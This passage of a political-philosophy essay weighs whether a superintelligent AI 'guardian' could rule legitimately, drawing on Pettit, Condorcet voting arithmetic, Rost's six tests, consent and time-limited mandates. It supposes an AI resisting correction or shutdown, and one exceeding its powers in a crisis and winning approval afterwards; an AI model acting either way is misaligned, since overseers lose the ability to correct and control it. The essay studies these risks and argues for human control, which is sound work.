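Philip Pettit would object to the guardian even if it never made a bad decision. His example is Nora, the wife in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald adores her and lets her do nearly anything she likes, but law and custom allow him to stop her whenever he wants. Pettit thinks Nora is unfree, because everything she does depends on Torvald's goodwill. People under a kind guardian would be in Nora's position. Pettit thinks the state avoids dominating its citizens only if they share control over it equally.

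Outcome theorists find this puzzling because, if there is no chance that the guardian will ever interfere wrongly, people can plan their lives as securely as if it didn't exist. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have argued that someone's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere, not on whether they could. This is a good reply if the guardian's reliability is certain. Pettit's remaining complaint is then about status, because Nora has to ask and hope where a citizen can insist. Many people would give up a lot of comfort to avoid being in Nora's position, but they probably wouldn't give up 100,000 lives a year to avoid it.

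Another reply is that if the mere ability to interfere with someone counts as domination, then domination is everywhere. Even in a perfect democracy, enough of Nora's neighbours could together lock her up. But they would have to find each other and agree on a plan, and other people could notice and stop them. A superintelligence that controlled the police and the power stations could act without facing these obstacles.

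Pettit's objection applies even to an AI that holds no office. Torvald has power over Nora even on days when he gives no orders, and a superintelligence that nobody could restrain would have power over everyone even if it only gave advice. If only its developer could restrain it, the developer would be the master. On this view, people need a say before anyone builds such a system, as well as before anyone puts it in charge.

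### A thousand and one voters

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a crowd of ordinary voters can make better decisions than a very good expert. The guardian's defenders usually assume that the expert would do better. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter has a 55 per cent chance of being right, regardless of whether the others are right.

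On average, about 551 of them vote for the correct answer. The number varies from vote to vote, with a standard deviation of √(1,001 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 16. The majority is wrong only if the number falls below 501, which is more than three standard deviations below the average and happens less than once in a thousand votes. The majority is therefore right about 99.9 per cent of the time. An expert who is right 95 per cent of the time makes roughly 70 times as many mistakes.

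Now suppose that some of the voters copy an AI that is also right 95 per cent of the time:

| Voters who copy the AI | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| 50 | 99.6% |
| 100 | about 97% |
| 200 | 95% |
| All 1,001 | 95% |

If all 1,001 voters copy the AI, the majority is right only as often as the AI is. The result is practically the same if only a fifth of them copy it. When the AI is wrong, its 200 followers all vote the wrong way, and the other 801 almost never produce the 501 correct votes needed. Yet each person who copies the AI raises her own accuracy from 55 to 95 per cent, so she has no obvious reason to stop.

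The example overstates how reliable real electorates are, because voters read the same newspapers and make many of the same mistakes. If each voter were right 45 per cent of the time, the majority would be wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. A superintelligence that was right 99.99 per cent of the time would be right more often than the majority of the 1,001 voters in the example. The example can't show that democracy is better than a guardian, but it gives people a reason to form their own opinions before asking an AI, and to use several AIs that make different mistakes.

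### Rulers nobody can follow

Rost doubts that existing theories of government apply to a superintelligence at all. These theories assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable understanding. Citizens must be able to follow a justification before they can accept or reject it, and they can't contest a decision if they can't tell that something is wrong with it.

To test this, Rost imagines an arrangement much more modest than Plato's. A superintelligence does one specified job, such as checking whether countries are keeping a treaty. Human institutions keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and must renew it periodically. Rost also assumes that the AI is trying to do its job. The arrangement still runs into trouble on all six of Rost's tests:

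| Test | Problem | What might solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can't follow the AI's reasons | New theory |
| Accountability | Overseers can't judge its explanations or be sure of punishing it | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) | It may be able to resist | Technical progress |
| Non-domination | It could interfere at will | New theory |
| Subsidiarity (leaving decisions at the lowest level that can handle them) | Its success keeps widening its job | Better institutions |
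| Resilience | Too much depends on one system | Better institutions |

Rost's most useful finding is that the tests stop being independent of each other when an AI is far more capable than its overseers. If a central banker explains her decisions badly, members of parliament can still see what inflation is doing, and politicians can replace her when her term ends. But understanding such an AI, holding it to account and contesting its decisions would all require an ability to judge its work that the overseers lack, so a government could add more committees and still have no real check on it.

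The argument has a weakness in how it defines a "radical" gap between ruler and ruled. Rost calls the gap radical when overseers can no longer evaluate the ruler well enough for the usual checks to work, which makes it true almost by definition that those checks fail. Rost answers a charge of circularity by showing that the tests give varied results for existing institutions such as central banks and the European Commission. This shows that the tests can be passed, but people run all those institutions, so it doesn't show that every superintelligence would fail them.

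People may be able to judge some of a guardian's decisions without understanding as much as it does, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 works. A weak chess player can also see who won a game between two grandmasters. Rost replies that a guardian could influence the measures by which people judge it, and might be the only one who knew whether they were good measures. This problem is serious for a guardian that runs a whole economy, but much less so for an AI that predicts floods. The premise that judging a guardian requires comparable understanding therefore holds best for large questions, where nobody can look up the answer afterwards. Rost also suggests confining such an AI to areas where people can assess the results.

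### Who could agree to build it?

If Pettit is right that a superintelligence could dominate people merely by existing, its developers need permission before they build it. Lazar asks on what basis AI companies could consider themselves democratically authorised to pursue such a disruptive technology. The companies can accept risks for themselves but not for everyone else. Some of their own staff have asked Washington to help plan a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in July in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

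OpenAI's leaders have come some way towards accepting that it isn't for them to decide how far AI should go. In 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that trying to stop superintelligence would be risky and difficult, and might need something like global surveillance. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and said that society must set them. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They also say that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They therefore reject an uncontrolled guardian even if it is aligned, as its defenders assume.

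Under their proposal, AI companies would agree on a series of capability limits and pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The companies would measure capability partly by "perplexity", which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. This is a strange way to compare AI with people, because even fairly small language models predict the next word better than people do. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal gives governments no specific role and doesn't settle where the first limit should be or who would check it. The companies would write the standards, even though society is supposed to decide. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a rival plan the same day. It would write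 the rules into law and let public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release. That would be an improvement, because voters can replace legislators.

The limits would still bind only the countries that adopted them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would cap the computing power used in AI training and have inspectors track AI chips. It acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. States can sign treaties on their citizens' behalf, but China's citizens have no free vote on who governs them, and two governments can't consent for the rest of the world. The two governments have a better claim to delay superintelligence than to build it, since a delay leaves others free to decide later. But waiting also harms people, such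 as those who die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured.

The best-known demand for wider consent is the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. Rost counts over 133,000 signatures, about one person in 60,000 worldwide.

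An American poll released with it found that 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded from this that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because people can want regulation or have no opinion without opposing a race. "Buy-in" is also vague. It could mean a favourable poll, which would measure perceived legitimacy, or a vote, which might give authorisation.

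A vote of the whole world would be fairer than an American poll. Suppose 60 per cent of the world's adults voted to build a guardian that nobody could later remove. A majority can usually bind a minority because everyone had an equal say and the losers can try again. This majority would take that chance away from the losers, from its own members if they changed their minds, and from everyone who grew up afterwards. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because the freedom that entitles him to make contracts can't include a right to give up that freedom for good. A vote for a permanent guardian seems invalid for much the same reason.

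Bentham's Bulldog suggests a route that might not need such a vote. If conscious AI systems, or "digital minds", deserve political rights, they could eventually outnumber and outvote people in ordinary elections. It would be wrong to exclude beings with a real claim to a vote. But anyone who could copy a digital mind a million times overnight could create a million voters, so equal votes wouldn't bring equal influence unless someone controlled the copying.

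A guardian might rule for thousands of years, and people who aren't born yet can't consent to it. Thomas Jefferson thought that the living have no right to bind the next generation, and he calculated in 1789 that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. His scheme would have been chaotic for property and pensions, but an expiry date suits a guardian's rule. The nearest we can come to future people's consent is to leave them able to reject the guardian.

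### A mandate that runs out

The Romans sometimes gave one man almost unlimited power for up to six months. As Rost recounts, they made Cincinnatus dictator in 458 BC to deal with a military crisis, and he resigned after 16 days. Roman dictators usually gave up power because they lived among people who expected them to and could punish them if they didn't. A superintelligence might have neither reason to do so. To end its mandate, people would need to be able to take its powers away, which requires engineers to work out how to build a very capable system that accepts being switched off.

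Bentham's Bulldog discussed with the research group Forethought whether a handover should be reversible at all, or whether people should "tie ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. An irreversible handover might stop people from dismissing the guardian the first time it told them something unpleasant. But Ulysses chose the route home himself, and his men untied him once the danger had passed. An irreversible guardian would choose society's direction itself, and people could never take that power back.

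Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a more limited aim, in which people would rely on AI systems to deal with the risks from powerful AI, while keeping options open and leaving long-term decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth, to humans. This aim fits Raz's independence condition and avoids most of Estlund's objection, because people who disagree about the good life can still agree that they don't want to go extinct. It also fits the argument of *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) that legitimate authorisation is always conditional, and that deferring to a superintelligence whose judgement nobody felt qualified to resist would make authorisation unconditional.

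A limited mandate can grow without anyone breaking a rule. Rost describes legislators who see an AI succeed at one job and sensibly give it another, then another. The AI might also exceed its powers in a crisis, do well, and receive approval afterwards. A fixed limit would sometimes prevent the AI from helping, and people might die as a result, so outcome theorists have a reason to oppose strict limits. If the AI has to act within minutes, a legislature could authorise that particular response in advance and review each use.

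Voters may pay no more attention than employees who stay in a British pension scheme by default, so the guardian's powers should lapse on a fixed date unless a legislature votes to continue them. As with Albania's tenders, legislators would have little real choice if nobody could do the work without the AI. To prevent that, a country would have to train people to do the work and let them do it for a few months every year or two, even if they did it worse than the AI.
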